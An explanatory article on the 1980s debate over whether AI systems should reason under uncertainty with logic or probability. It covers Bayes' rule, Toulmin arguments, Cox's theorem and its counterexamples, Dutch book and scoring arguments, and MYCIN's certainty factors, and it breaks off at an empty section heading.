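# Logic and probability as ways of handling uncertainty in AI, and whether they are rivals

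## What were the two sides arguing about?

In the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disputed whether a machine should use logic or probability to draw conclusions and make decisions when its information is incomplete or unreliable. Researchers in the logical tradition write knowledge down as explicit statements and rules, from which a program builds reasons for and against a conclusion. Researchers in the probabilistic tradition assign each statement a probability, and the program combines these numbers by the laws of probability. John Fox argued in 1985 that the two groups had misjudged their disagreement, and that one could extend probability without rejecting it.

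### A patient who has lost weight

Fox (2003), in *Probability, logic and the cognitive foundations of rational belief*, describes a patient who has suddenly lost weight. The cause could be a gastric ulcer, which can discourage normal eating, or secret dieting. She has pain after meals, which suggests an ulcer because stomach acid irritates the pain receptors that an ulcer exposes. But she is only 20, and the doctor in the example knows that such ulcers are very rare before 50. The doctor must still form a view, if only to choose the next test.

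In classical logic, a conclusion follows with certainty from its premises. A typical step applies an if-then rule: if a patient has an ulcer, she loses weight; this patient has an ulcer; therefore she loses weight. A doctor needs to reason from the weight loss to its cause, but that step is invalid because dieting also causes weight loss. Reversing the rule ("if a patient loses weight and has pain after meals, she has an ulcer") makes the step valid, but the reversed rule is false because some patients with both signs have no ulcer.

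Another difficulty is that in classical logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion. If the doctor's premises proved an ulcer and a later examination showed a sound stomach, the ulcer conclusion would still follow, but the premises would now contradict each other. A doctor who is sure that the cause is either an ulcer or dieting can still use logic to deduce dieting once a test excludes the ulcer. Until that test comes back, though, logic gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

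### Probability as frequency and as belief

Probability offers a way to rank them, but people disagree about what the numbers mean. Read as a frequency, a probability of 0.1 for an ulcer means that one in ten patients of this kind have one. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* notes that, strictly, this reading allows no probability for a single case, such as whether a particular Mr. Jones has pneumonia. Read as a degree of belief, the same 0.1 measures how strongly the doctor believes, given what she knows, that this patient has an ulcer. In practice the two readings are often connected, since a doctor who knows nothing else about Mr. Jones may reasonably start with the frequency among people like him as her degree of belief.

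In his memoir *Heckerthoughts* (2023), the computer scientist David Heckerman describes a way to put a number on a belief, such as the belief that a patient has an ulcer. A person imagines a wheel of fortune with part of its face shaded, and adjusts the shading until the wheel seems as likely to stop in the shaded part as the patient is to have an ulcer. The shaded fraction is then the person's degree of belief. Nobody can reliably tell 0.601 from 0.599 in this way, but Heckerman answers that decisions seldom depend on such small differences.

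Bayes' rule shows how a probability should change when evidence arrives. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients with unexplained weight loss have an ulcer, and that pain after meals occurs in 80% of those with an ulcer and in 20% of the others.

| | Pain after meals | No pain after meals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulcer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No ulcer | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

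Before the doctor asks about pain, the probability of an ulcer is 0.1: this is the prior. Once she learns of the pain, only the 260 patients in the first column matter, and 80 of them have an ulcer, so the posterior is 80/260, or about 0.31. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E) = 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

The vertical bar means "given". The same calculation is shorter in odds. The prior odds of an ulcer are 1 to 9. Pain is four times as probable with an ulcer as without one (0.8 against 0.2), so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31, as before. The patient's age affects the prior. If only one in a hundred 20-year-olds with this complaint has an ulcer, the same pain raises the probability from 1% to about 4%, and dieting or some other cause remains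 far more likely.

The arithmetic of Bayes' rule is uncontroversial and holds for both frequencies and degrees of belief. Heckerman complains that people often confuse the rule with Bayesian thinking, which goes further by making beliefs obey the rules of probability.

### The price of the numbers

Suppose now that the patient's sister also mentions the pain. On its own, her report might also have a likelihood ratio of about 4, and multiplying again gives odds of 16 to 9, a probability of 0.64. That is too high, because the sister knows of the pain only from the patient's complaints, so her report adds almost no evidence. Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid when the findings are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one finding doesn't change the probability of the other. The complaint and the sister's report are far from conditionally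 independent.

Without such an assumption, a program needs the probability of every combination of statements. Two yes-or-no statements, "ulcer" and "pain", have four combinations, as in the table. The four probabilities must add up to 1, so three of them fix the fourth. With n statements there are 2ⁿ combinations and 2ⁿ − 1 numbers to find, which is 1,023 for ten statements, more than a million for twenty and more than a billion for thirty. If all the findings are conditionally independent given a single yes-or-no hypothesis, the program needs one prior and two probabilities per finding, so twenty statements (the hypothesis and 19 findings) take 39 numbers.

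Critics of probability before 1985 therefore saw a choice between a table that nobody could fill in and an independence assumption that was usually false. Heckerman, looking back, thinks they missed a middle course, the Bayesian network. This is a graph of variables whose missing links represent only the conditional independences that hold in the problem at hand. Even with the crude independence assumption, a planned system covering over 60 diseases and over 100 features of diseased tissue would have required his medical colleague to supply almost ten thousand probabilities.

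### What an argument is

The logical side had its own answer to the failure of classical logic, based on a looser notion of argument. In this debate, an argument is a chain of reasoning that gives a reason to believe or doubt a claim without necessarily proving it. Fox writes that it has "the form but not the force of a proof".

The standard example is that Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably he is a British subject. It comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's book *The Uses of Argument* (1958), which attacked the idea of formal logic as a universal science of good reasoning. Verheij's *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (2009) sets out the six elements that Toulmin found in such an argument. They fit the case of the weight-loss patient equally well.

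| Element | Harry | The patient |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: what the arguer asserts | Harry is a British subject | She has an ulcer |
| Datum: the fact the claim rests on | He was born in Bermuda | She has pain after meals |
| Warrant: the general rule linking the two | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject | Acid irritates the receptors that an ulcer exposes |
| Backing: the authority for the rule | British nationality statutes | The physiology of the stomach |
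| Qualifier: the strength of the step | Presumably | Presumably |
| Rebuttal: circumstances that would upset it | His parents were aliens, or he has become an American | An examination shows a sound stomach |

The rebuttals work in different ways. If Harry's parents were both aliens, he was still born in Bermuda, but that fact no longer supports the conclusion that he is British. If he has since become a naturalised American, there is a separate reason to think the conclusion false. Either discovery defeats the argument in the sense used in the later literature, where one argument defeats another by supporting the opposite claim or by attacking the step from reason to claim. Toulmin also distinguished the datum from the absence of a rebuttal. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates the presumption that he is British, and learning that his parents were not aliens only protects that presumption.

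The patient's case has at least one argument on each side, and combining them is what Fox calls aggregation. In the simplest form, a program counts the arguments. If there are several independent arguments for one claim and only one for its competitor, there is more reason for confidence in the first, even if nobody can say how strong any of the arguments is. Independence matters as much here as it did for the probabilities. Counting the patient's complaint and the sister's report as two arguments is the same mistake as multiplying by 4 twice.

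On Fox's account, arguments keep the grounds of a belief, while an agent that holds only the number 0.31 cannot explain or reconsider how it got there. A probabilist could fairly reply that a program can also store its likelihood ratios and show that the pain multiplied the odds by 4. The dispute was therefore not simply about whether a system could give reasons for its beliefs.

### From 1969 to the first meeting on uncertainty

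AI began closer to logic than to probability. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, and Patrick Hayes conceded in 1969 that a general reasoning formalism would eventually have to allow statements about the probabilities of events. But they objected to attaching a probability to every statement, because the information needed to do so was not usually available and nobody knew how to assign probabilities to statements containing "all" or "some" that matched how strongly people believed them. They also recognized that plain logic handles exceptions badly. Someone who looks up a telephone number and dials it will normally get through, but the page may be torn or the line dead, and no one can list every such mishap in advance. Around 1980 this problem led researchers to develop non-monotonic logics, in which new information can withdraw an earlier conclusion.

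Meanwhile, builders of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by chaining together many if-then rules, needed a practical way to handle uncertainty. Several, including the makers of the medical system MYCIN at Stanford, attached a number to each rule. Doyle (1983), in *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction*, quotes a rule from an investment adviser: if the client is in the 50% income bracket and studies market trends carefully, there is evidence (0.8) for investing in high technology. Doyle reports that experts gave the rule readily but resisted giving the number, and often gave a different one when asked again on another day. Doyle proposed replacing the numbers with exceptions, in rules of the form "conclude C from A unless B".

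In the early 1980s, some critics of probability wanted to represent uncertainty with different numbers, and others wanted no numbers at all. When Heckerman arrived at Stanford after six years of physics, his teachers told him "very clearly" that probability was not a good measure of uncertainty and that MYCIN's certainty factors were better. By his account, Judea Pearl and Peter Cheeseman brought the debate into the open at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The blog post *Funny AI history fact* (2007) reproduces a recollection by Ray Solomonoff, an early theorist of machine learning, that an AAAI meeting in about 1984 voted to declare probability irrelevant to AI. It is safer to treat the vote as an anecdote. *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence* (Parsons, 1994) mentions only a mainstream opinion that probabilistic methods needed too much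 computation and too much data, and a "somewhat frosty reception" for anyone who defended them.

The probabilists responded by organising their own meeting, the first Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, held in Los Angeles on 10–12 July 1985 according to its proceedings (Kanal and Lemmer, 2013). The conference also drew doubters, and Parsons, a non-probabilist, recalls heated debates that cooled by the end of the decade. He thought the two sides had agreed to respect each other, but the probabilists he overheard between sessions thought they had won.

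### A rivalry wrongly cast

Some advocates of probability did make exclusive claims for it. Peter Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) set out to refute the objections one by one, and argued that probability should be understood as a measure of belief because defining it as a frequency drastically narrows its use. The statistician Dennis Lindley went furthest. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987), he called probability the only satisfactory description of uncertainty and challenged anyone to show another method doing something that probability could not do better.

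These claims address a different question from the complaints of McCarthy, Hayes and Doyle. Lindley was concerned with what rules a coherent set of beliefs must obey, and Doyle with what an expert can tell a programmer in practice, so both could be right.

The 1985 conference included a paper that took roughly this view. Fox (1985), in *Three Arguments for Extending the Framework of Probability*, regretted that the debate had been "cast as a rivalry" between AI methods and classical probability, and offered three arguments that he said implied no challenge to classical methods:

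1. There are several types of uncertainty, and a system should represent possibility and plausibility explicitly, as well as probability.
2. Poorly defined problems call for weak methods, which assume little and promise less than a full probabilistic model.
3. A system should hold descriptions of different uncertainty calculi (sets of rules for measuring and combining uncertainty) and be able to choose between them.

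Although Fox offered peace, he also complained in the body of the paper that expert-system designers had so far only added numerical coefficients to existing kinds of rule. He favoured the "more radical" view that AI's goals require new ideas about probability itself.

By 2003 Fox was more critical, arguing that traditional views of probability could not meet all the demands of complex real-world domains. He regrouped his arguments as historical, practical and cognitive. The historical argument was that disputes over the meaning of probability had recurred since the seventeenth century and showed no sign of ending. The practical argument was that real decisions often lack the numbers, and sometimes even the structure, that probabilistic methods require. The cognitive argument was that traditional theories made no provision for agents, human or artificial, that set their own goals, cope with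 surprises and explain themselves to others. Yet he also reported a result with Simon Parsons that fits better with extending probability than with replacing it: under suitable technical constraints, a procedure built on arguments can be equivalent to a standard Bayesian one.

Fox based his practical argument against Lindley on one of Lindley's own passages. Lindley had written that essentially the only sensible way to decide is to quantify the uncertainties as probabilities, quantify the consequences as utilities (numbers for how good or bad each outcome would be), and take the action with the greatest expected utility. He added that the first task is to list the possible actions, and that he had no scientific advice on how to do that. Fox replied that in everyday medicine, working out which diagnoses to consider and which findings bear on them is the core of the job. In the example of the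 weight-loss patient, somebody had to think of dieting before anyone could give it a probability.

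## Why did some hold that probability alone is enough?

Cheeseman and Lindley had two kinds of reason for claiming that probability alone is enough. They thought that most objections to probability came from misunderstanding it, above all from treating every probability as a frequency. They also relied on a family of theorems, according to which any sensible measure of uncertainty obeys the laws of probability. The theorems matter more, because answering the objections would not rule out probability's rivals.

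### The claim

Cheeseman argued that "probability is all that is needed". He called alternatives such as certainty factors, fuzzy logic (in which a statement can be partly true) and the belief functions of Dempster and Shafer "at best unnecessary and at worst misleading". He defined a probability as always depending on some evidence, so two doctors with different information can give the same patient different probabilities of an ulcer without either being wrong, though two ideal reasoners with the same information should agree.

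Cheeseman thought that when a statement's probability is close enough to 0 or 1, a reasoner can treat the statement as settled and use logic, which is usually easier. He also thought that practical reasoning needs logic to find the possibilities and work out their consequences, and probability to weigh them. His claim that no other representation or calculus was necessary applied only to the weighing.

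Three years after challenging the rival methods, Lindley (1990) spoke in a lecture of "the inevitability of probability" and said that, because of mathematical proof, the rules for combining uncertainties were no longer a matter of "whim or fancy". If he was right, a program that attaches numbers to uncertain statements either uses probability under another name or breaks a rule that its own designer would accept. Cheeseman drew the same conclusion from a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946.

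### Cox's derivation

Cox started with degrees of belief that need not be probabilities. Heckerman gives a short modern version of Cox's argument. Its first assumption is that one real number can express how strongly a person believes a statement. Here b(x) is the belief in x, and b(x | y) is the belief in x given y.

The second assumption concerns "and". To judge whether a patient has both an ulcer and pain after meals, a doctor can judge how believable the ulcer is, and then how believable the pain would be if she had one. Cox assumed that these two judgments settle the matter, so that some function F gives

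b(x and y) = F(b(x | y), b(y))

Nothing so far makes F multiplication. The derivation requires only that F be continuous and that raising either input raise the result.

Now add a third statement, z. The doctor can combine x with y first and bring in z afterwards, or combine y with z first and bring in x afterwards. Both routes lead to the belief in all three statements, so they must give the same number:

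F(b(x | y and z), F(b(y | z), b(z))) = F(F(b(x | y and z), b(y | z)), b(z))

A function for which the grouping makes no difference, as with addition and multiplication, is associative. The mathematician János Aczél proved that every continuous, increasing and associative function is ordinary addition on a changed scale. Heckerman's comparison is the slide rule, which multiplies numbers by adding lengths. We can equally well choose the scale so that F becomes multiplication. Writing p for belief on that scale, we get the product rule:

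p(x and y) = p(x | y) × p(y)

The third assumption concerns "not". Cox supposed that the belief in a statement fixes the belief in its opposite, through some decreasing function S. Applying S twice must return the original belief. A stronger condition comes from another pair of routes. Let v be the belief that the patient has an ulcer and u the belief that she has a bleeding ulcer. How strongly should the doctor believe in an ulcer that is not bleeding? She can start from the ulcer and multiply by the belief that it isn't bleeding, which gives v × S(u/v). Or she can start from "no bleeding ulcer", which has belief S(u). Given that, the belief in no ulcer at all is S(v)/S(u), so the belief in an ulcer is S of that ratio. The two routes must agree:

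v × S(u/v) = S(u) × S(S(v)/S(u))

With suitable smoothness, the only solutions have the form S(u) = (1 − uᵐ)^(1/m), for some positive constant m. Raising every belief to the power m leaves the product rule intact and turns this formula into the sum rule:

p(not x) = 1 − p(x)

These two rules yield the rest of finite probability theory, including Bayes' rule. Cox showed that beliefs are probabilities up to a change of scale. An agent that always reported the square of a probability, say 0.25 for an even chance, would satisfy every condition, and taking square roots would recover its probabilities.

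### Which assumption to deny

Critics who reject the conclusion must reject a premise, and they have picked different ones. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (Van Horn, 2017) sets out their objections. Shafer objects to the single number and to both functions. With a belief function, a doctor may commit 0.3 to an ulcer and nothing to its absence, leaving 0.7 uncommitted, so her belief that there is an ulcer doesn't determine her belief that there is none. The philosopher Mark Colyvan objects that Cox presumes the law of the excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. This assumption is safe for "she has an ulcer" but doubtful for a vague statement such as "she is thin".

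Cox's result also depends on the conditions he places on F. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade found a system that takes the belief in "x and y" to be the smaller of the two inputs. It has one number per statement, a function for "and" and a function for "not", yet no change of scale makes it a probability. Cox's conditions exclude it because raising the second input can leave the result unchanged. For example, the smaller of 0.3 and 0.5 is 0.3, and so is the smaller of 0.3 and 0.8. That exclusion is easy to accept for degrees of belief, since a doctor who becomes surer that an ulcer would cause pain ought to become surer that the patient has both an ulcer and pain.

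A more surprising problem came to light in the 1990s, with Halpern's *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, built a belief function that meets all the conditions above and still isn't a probability on any scale. It has only 12 possible worlds, in four groups of three. Each world has a weight, and the belief in a set of worlds, given a larger set, is its share of the larger set's weight. (The later groups are heavier by huge factors, which do not affect the ratios within a group.) In each group, take the first world, then the first two, then all three. The two successive shares are the inputs to F, and the overall share is its output:

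| Group | Weights | What F must give |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | F(3/5, 5/19) = 3/19 |

So far this is ordinary probability, and F is multiplication. Halpern then moves a tiny weight δ from the first world of group 4 to the second, but only for beliefs conditioned on the whole of that group or on a set containing it. The last entry becomes (3 − δ)/19. F can combine 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in two ways. Grouping the first two gives F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19, while grouping the last two gives F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19. F is no longer associative, so no change of scale can turn it into multiplication.

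The agent never reaches a contradiction, because no single chain of nested statements contains those three shares in succession. Cox's two-routes argument applies only to triples of numbers that such a chain produces, and a finite problem produces only finitely many. Halpern's F is nevertheless smooth and increasing, as the derivation requires. The standard proofs had skipped this step, including one by Heckerman in 1988, and Heckerman's later memoir still requires only that the function be continuous and steadily increasing.

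The beliefs in the counterexample never differ from true probabilities by more than δ, which can be as small as one likes, so it does not provide a rival method. Halpern conjectured that all such counterexamples are in some sense close to a probability. He also said he was not suggesting that anyone abandon probability, which has many other justifications.

### The repairs and what they cost

Jeff Paris had already proved Cox's theorem rigorously in 1994, using an extra assumption called density. Under this assumption, for any three numbers between 0 and 1, there is a chain of nested statements in which the degree of belief in each statement given the one before it comes as close as you like to the corresponding number. This requires infinitely many statements. Terenin and Draper (2015) observe in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* that such proofs don't cover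 the roll of two dice. This is awkward for the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who built a philosophy of statistics on Cox's theorem. He insisted on starting from finite sets, but a step in his own proof needs an infinite one.

One alternative Halpern considers in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* is to require F to be associative, and S to satisfy its equations, for all numbers, including those that are nobody's degree of belief. Cox had made these assumptions in 1946, as Halpern acknowledged after a correction. Another is to add an endless series of coin tosses to every problem, so that even a doctor's medical problem must include beliefs about coins. Halpern found it more reasonable to require the same F and S for all problems, so that a belief of 0.5 has the same strength in medicine as in weather forecasting. All these versions rule out an agent with only a few grades of belief, such as "unlikely",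 "even" and "likely".

Terenin and Draper replace the density assumption with a requirement that the theory still work when the same event can happen again. *The universal logic of repeated experiments* (2026) makes a similar repair using indefinitely repeated experiments. Outside this specialist literature, writers often present the theorem without its history. For example, *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) presents it as proof that probability is the only consistent extension of logic under "certain natural assumptions".

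Van Horn's repair is the cleanest for finite problems, because it doesn't assume that plausibility is a number at all. It asks for four things:

1. Logically equivalent statements are equally plausible.
2. Defining a new term changes no plausibility.
3. Adding irrelevant information changes none either.
4. If one statement implies another but not the reverse, the first is strictly less plausible.

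Van Horn proves that the plausibility of a statement must then behave as the fraction of worlds in which the statement is true, among all possible worlds that fit the premises. If the doctor knows only that the patient has an ulcer, is dieting, or both, three worlds fit. The patient has an ulcer in two of them, so the probability of an ulcer is 2/3.

No doctor would accept that figure for a 20-year-old, because doctors know much more than the premise contains. The theorem gives a sensible answer only if the premises contain all the relevant knowledge as true-or-false statements. Van Horn leaves open whether such knowledge can always be written that way.

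### Bets and penalties

Lindley relied less on Cox than on arguments about bets and scores, which derive the same laws from what happens to an agent that breaks them. Suppose an agent's degree of belief in a statement is the price it will pay for a ticket worth 1 if the statement is true. If its degree of belief is 0.6 for rain tomorrow and also 0.6 for no rain, a bookmaker can sell it both tickets for 1.2. Only one ticket will pay out, so the agent loses 0.2 whether or not it rains.

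| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the two tickets | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Payment on the rain ticket | 1 | 0 |
| Payment on the dry ticket | 0 | 1 |
| Result for the agent | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The agent loses 0.2 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Beliefs of 0.4 and 0.4 also guarantee a loss, since the bookmaker can buy both tickets from the agent for 0.8 and collect 1. The agent avoids a sure loss only if its prices add up to 1, as the sum rule requires. Similar bets guarantee a loss for an agent whose beliefs break the other laws of probability.

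The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* he mentioned it only in passing, and people still argue about what he meant it to show. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed it into a full theory. In his game the agent names one price, and the opponent then decides whether to buy or sell. The argument depends heavily on that rule, because an agent that would buy either ticket at 0.4 and sell either at 0.6 is safe from both traps, yet has no single degree of belief in rain. The Dutch book is therefore a much clearer argument against giving inconsistent single numbers than against declining to give one.

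The scoring argument uses a penalty for inaccuracy instead of a bookmaker. The penalty for each belief is the square of its distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. An agent with a belief of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whether or not it rains. Beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5 would give 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, again in either case. The first pair is inadmissible, meaning that some other pair has a lower penalty whatever happens.

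In 1982 Lindley extended this argument from squares to a wide family of penalties. He found that any admissible measure of uncertainty could be converted into a probability, and concluded that Dempster–Shafer belief functions and the possibility measures of Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, were inadmissible. Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers (1991), in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems*, replied that large classes of belief functions and fuzzy measures are admissible. This weakens his conclusion about the rival measures but does not refute his theorem, since when penalties are added, any admissible measure must be convertible into a probability. Their more basic objection was that de Finetti and Lindley had assumed that an agent adds up its penalties. If it combines them in some other way, a measure can be admissible without being convertible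 into a probability.

The philosopher John Norton expects every such proof to fail as a proof of necessity. In *Scoring rules*, he compares people who offer new ones to people trying to square the circle, because the premises must be at least as strong as the conclusion. But that is true of every valid proof, and a proof is still useful when its premises are easier to judge than its conclusion. For example, "your beliefs should not guarantee you a loss" is easier to judge than the sum rule.

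### Some model, but which one?

In *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis questions how much the theorems settle, even for someone who grants all their premises. The theorems establish that some probabilistic model matches a coherent agent's beliefs, but not that the model is small enough to use or that it fits the world.

A reasoner considering a claim X and six possible findings could have any of 64 sets of findings, from none to all six, so there are 64 conditional probabilities of X. Davis points out that any values strictly between 0 and 1 for these 64 numbers are coherent. Values of exactly 0 or 1 are excluded because further findings could not change them. A doctor could give an ulcer a probability of 0.9 on learning that the patient has pain, 0.1 on also learning of weight loss, and 0.9 again on learning that the patient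 is anaemic, without breaking any law of probability. This is possible because patients with all three signs may be a small and very unusual part of those with pain. The axioms do forbid cruder errors, such as giving two synonymous statements different probabilities, or holding that "x and y" is more probable than x.

Known probabilities often don't determine unknown ones. If one statement has probability 0.7 and another 0.6, the probability that at least one is true can be anywhere from 0.7 to 1. John Pollock complains in *Probable Probabilities* that the probability calculus constrains the probabilities of compound statements but falls far short of determining them.

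Davis's main example shows two coherent models that lead to opposite conclusions. A psychologist shows people photographs of Roman Catholic priests, all of them men, and asks how likely it is that all 400,000 priests in the world are male. A sensible model assigns an initial probability of, say, 0.1 to all priests being male and 0.1 to their all being female, and spreads the remaining 0.8 evenly over the proportions in between. Eleven photographs of men rule out the all-female hypothesis. If the proportion is unknown and evenly spread, the chance of 11 men in a row is 1 in 12, so the posterior probability that all priests are male is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8/12), or 0.6. If the model instead spread all of its initial probability evenly over the proportions, even 1,000 photographs would bring the probability only to about 0.0025.

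If the photographs instead showed babies born in Brazil last year, all of them boys, a sensible model would treat each baby as an independent coin toss, so each photograph would reveal nothing about the other babies. The probability that all of the roughly 5 million babies are boys starts at 1 in 2 to the power of 5 million and hardly changes. The same model would be absurd for priests, because nobody could ever conclude that priests are male without seeing every one. Someone who swapped the two models would be coherent in Cox's sense but, as Davis says, far more irrational in the ordinary sense than someone who makes a textbook probability error. People choose between the models using what they know about how churches appoint priests and how sex is determined at conception.

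A probabilistic model can also be correct but add nothing to a simple rule. Davis imagines applicants who take a ten-question test with a pass mark of 5, after which 90% of those who pass get the job and 90% of those who fail do not. The rule "five or more means hired" is right 90% of the time. A Bayesian network that links all ten answers directly to the hiring decision needs 1,024 numbers and about a million past cases to learn them, and a more compact network with hidden variables needs 84 numbers. A probabilist can attach the probability 0.9 to the rule, but the rule's author already knew that figure.

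Shafer had made a related point in the same journal issue as Lindley's challenge. In *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1987), he wrote that a probability argument "requires design as well as numerical inputs", and that the real challenge for AI was to build systems that could do this design. He thought belief functions needed such design too, so his point favours neither side.

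### What a designer can take from the theorems

Davis grants that if a good probabilistic model of a domain exists, a system will generally do better to combine its numbers by the laws of probability than by other rules. The theorems are also a useful test of any scheme that attaches one number to each statement. Unless the scheme is probability on another scale, or one of Halpern's near misses, it must break one of the conditions, and its designer ought to be able to say which one and why. Shafer can do this for belief functions, but it is harder for someone who chose a formula for convenience.

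Cox's conditions apply only to numerical beliefs, so a program that attaches no numbers to its beliefs, such as one using Doyle's "unless" rules, violates none of them. A probabilist could answer that the program still makes choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's choices among gambles meet certain conditions, they match those of an agent that maximises expected utility under some set of probabilities. But Davis's reply applies here too: the existence of matching probabilities is no reason for the program to calculate with them. Lindley also claimed that probability would do better than any alternative. Testing that claim requires trials that compare working systems, each using the rules or numbers that its builders could actually obtain.

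## What goes wrong when numbers are attached to rules?

In the 1980s, builders of expert systems relied on the certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 attached to a rule, more than on any other rival to probability. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan devised it at Stanford in the mid-1970s for MYCIN, a program that diagnosed meningitis and blood infections and chose antibiotics for them. They wanted to avoid the independence assumptions of the simple probabilistic programs of the day. Heckerman later showed that their main formula was probability on another scale, and that it needed even stronger independence assumptions.

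### How MYCIN combined its rules

A MYCIN rule might be that if an organism is gram-positive (it holds a certain purple stain) and grows in clumps, there is evidence that it is *Staphylococcus*. Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that the doctors who supplied such rules used phrases like "suggests" or "lends credence to". The team first planned to use ordinary probabilities, but it kept certainty factors partly because MYCIN was performing well and partly because some members wanted to ask the doctors for only one number per rule.

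A certainty factor measures a change in belief. A rule with a factor of 0.8 strongly raises belief in its conclusion, one with −0.5 lowers it, and one with 0 leaves it unchanged. A factor of 1 means the evidence proves the conclusion, and −1 means the evidence disproves it. By 1984 MYCIN had about 500 rules, and it combined their factors as follows.

| Situation | Combined factor |
|---|---|
| Two rules favour the same claim, with x and y | x + y − xy |
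| Two rules count against it, with x and y | x + y + xy |
| One favours it and the other counts against it | (x + y) / (1 − the smaller of the two sizes) |
| Evidence supports a rule's premise with x, and the rule itself has y | x × y, or 0 if x is negative |
| A premise joins two statements with "and" | the smaller factor |
| A premise joins two statements with "or" | the larger factor |

Heckerman works through a small example in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013, first presented in 1985). Liking parties is evidence that someone is an extrovert, with a certainty factor of 0.8, and liking solo backpacking trips is evidence against it, with a factor of −0.5. Being an extrovert is evidence that the person does some kind of social work, with a factor of 0.4. For someone who likes both parties and solo trips, the factor for "extrovert" is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 −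 0.5) = 0.6, so the factor for "does social work" is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

Until about 1977, MYCIN handled conflicting evidence by subtracting the evidence against a claim from the evidence for it. Eight or nine favourable rules could bring a claim to 0.999, and one contrary rule of 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, just under the 0.2 that MYCIN required to treat a claim as known. The formula that replaced this gives more than 0.99 for the same case. The team made the change because the old results looked wrong to them, but they had no agreed account of what a right result would be.

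### The same evidence in a different order

Shortliffe and Buchanan defined the certainty factor in terms of probability. If evidence raises the probability of a claim, the factor is the increase divided by the difference between 1 and the original probability. If evidence lowers the probability, the factor is the decrease divided by the original probability, with a minus sign.

Suppose a claim has a prior of 0.4, and two findings have factors of 0.7 and −0.5. If the favourable finding comes first, it raises the probability by 0.7 of the distance from 0.4 to 1, to 0.82, and the unfavourable finding then halves that to 0.41. If the unfavourable finding comes first, it halves 0.4 to 0.2, and the favourable one then raises the probability by 0.7 of the distance from 0.2 to 1, to 0.76. A patient would look more or less likely to have an infection depending on which laboratory report arrived first.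 MYCIN's formula combines 0.7 and −0.5 into 0.4 in either order, so the definition and the formula cannot both be right.

### A certainty factor as a change in log-odds

Heckerman dropped the definition and kept the properties the designers had wanted. The order and grouping of the evidence should not matter, equal and opposite factors should cancel, and a rule's factor should not depend on what else is known. He then asked which probabilistic quantities have these properties.

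Bayes' rule supplies one directly. As in the ulcer example, evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by its likelihood ratio, here written λ. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds − log prior odds = log λ

Each finding thus adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, and sums do not depend on order. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called this amount the "weight of evidence" in 1878, as Horvitz and Heckerman (2014), in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research*, point out. Log-odds run from minus infinity to plus infinity, so the last step is to squeeze log λ into the range from −1 to 1. One way of doing so is

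CF = 1 − 1/λ if λ is at least 1, and CF = λ − 1 if λ is below 1

This choice yields MYCIN's formulas exactly. Two favourable factors x and y correspond to likelihood ratios of 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − y). Multiplying the ratios and converting back gives 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which is x + y − xy. In the extrovert example, 0.8 multiplies the odds by 5 and −0.5 halves them, so the overall ratio is 2.5 and the combined factor is 1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6, as before. In the example with a prior of 0.4, the odds start at 2 to 3 and end at 10 to 9 in either order, a probability of about 0.53.

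Other ways of squeezing λ would also work, and Heckerman proved that every measure with the required properties is some rescaling of log λ. He worked mostly with a symmetrical version, (λ − 1)/(λ + 1), because it suggests a clear question to ask an expert. If the claim had a prior probability of 0.5, how probable would it be after the finding? If the answer is 0.9, the factor is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8.

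MYCIN's builders instead asked questions like "Given E how strongly do you believe in H?", which invites a posterior probability rather than a change in belief. The difference matters when a program ranks diagnoses. Adams, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976), imagines evidence that raises one hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.9 and another from 0.2 to 0.8. The original definition gives the first a factor of 0.5 and the second 0.75, so the less probable hypothesis ranks higher. Heckerman's version has the same problem, since it gives 0.56 and 0.94. Any measure of change will rank hypotheses by how much their probabilities have changed, but a doctor choosing a treatment also needs to know the starting probabilities.

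### The assumptions behind the formulas

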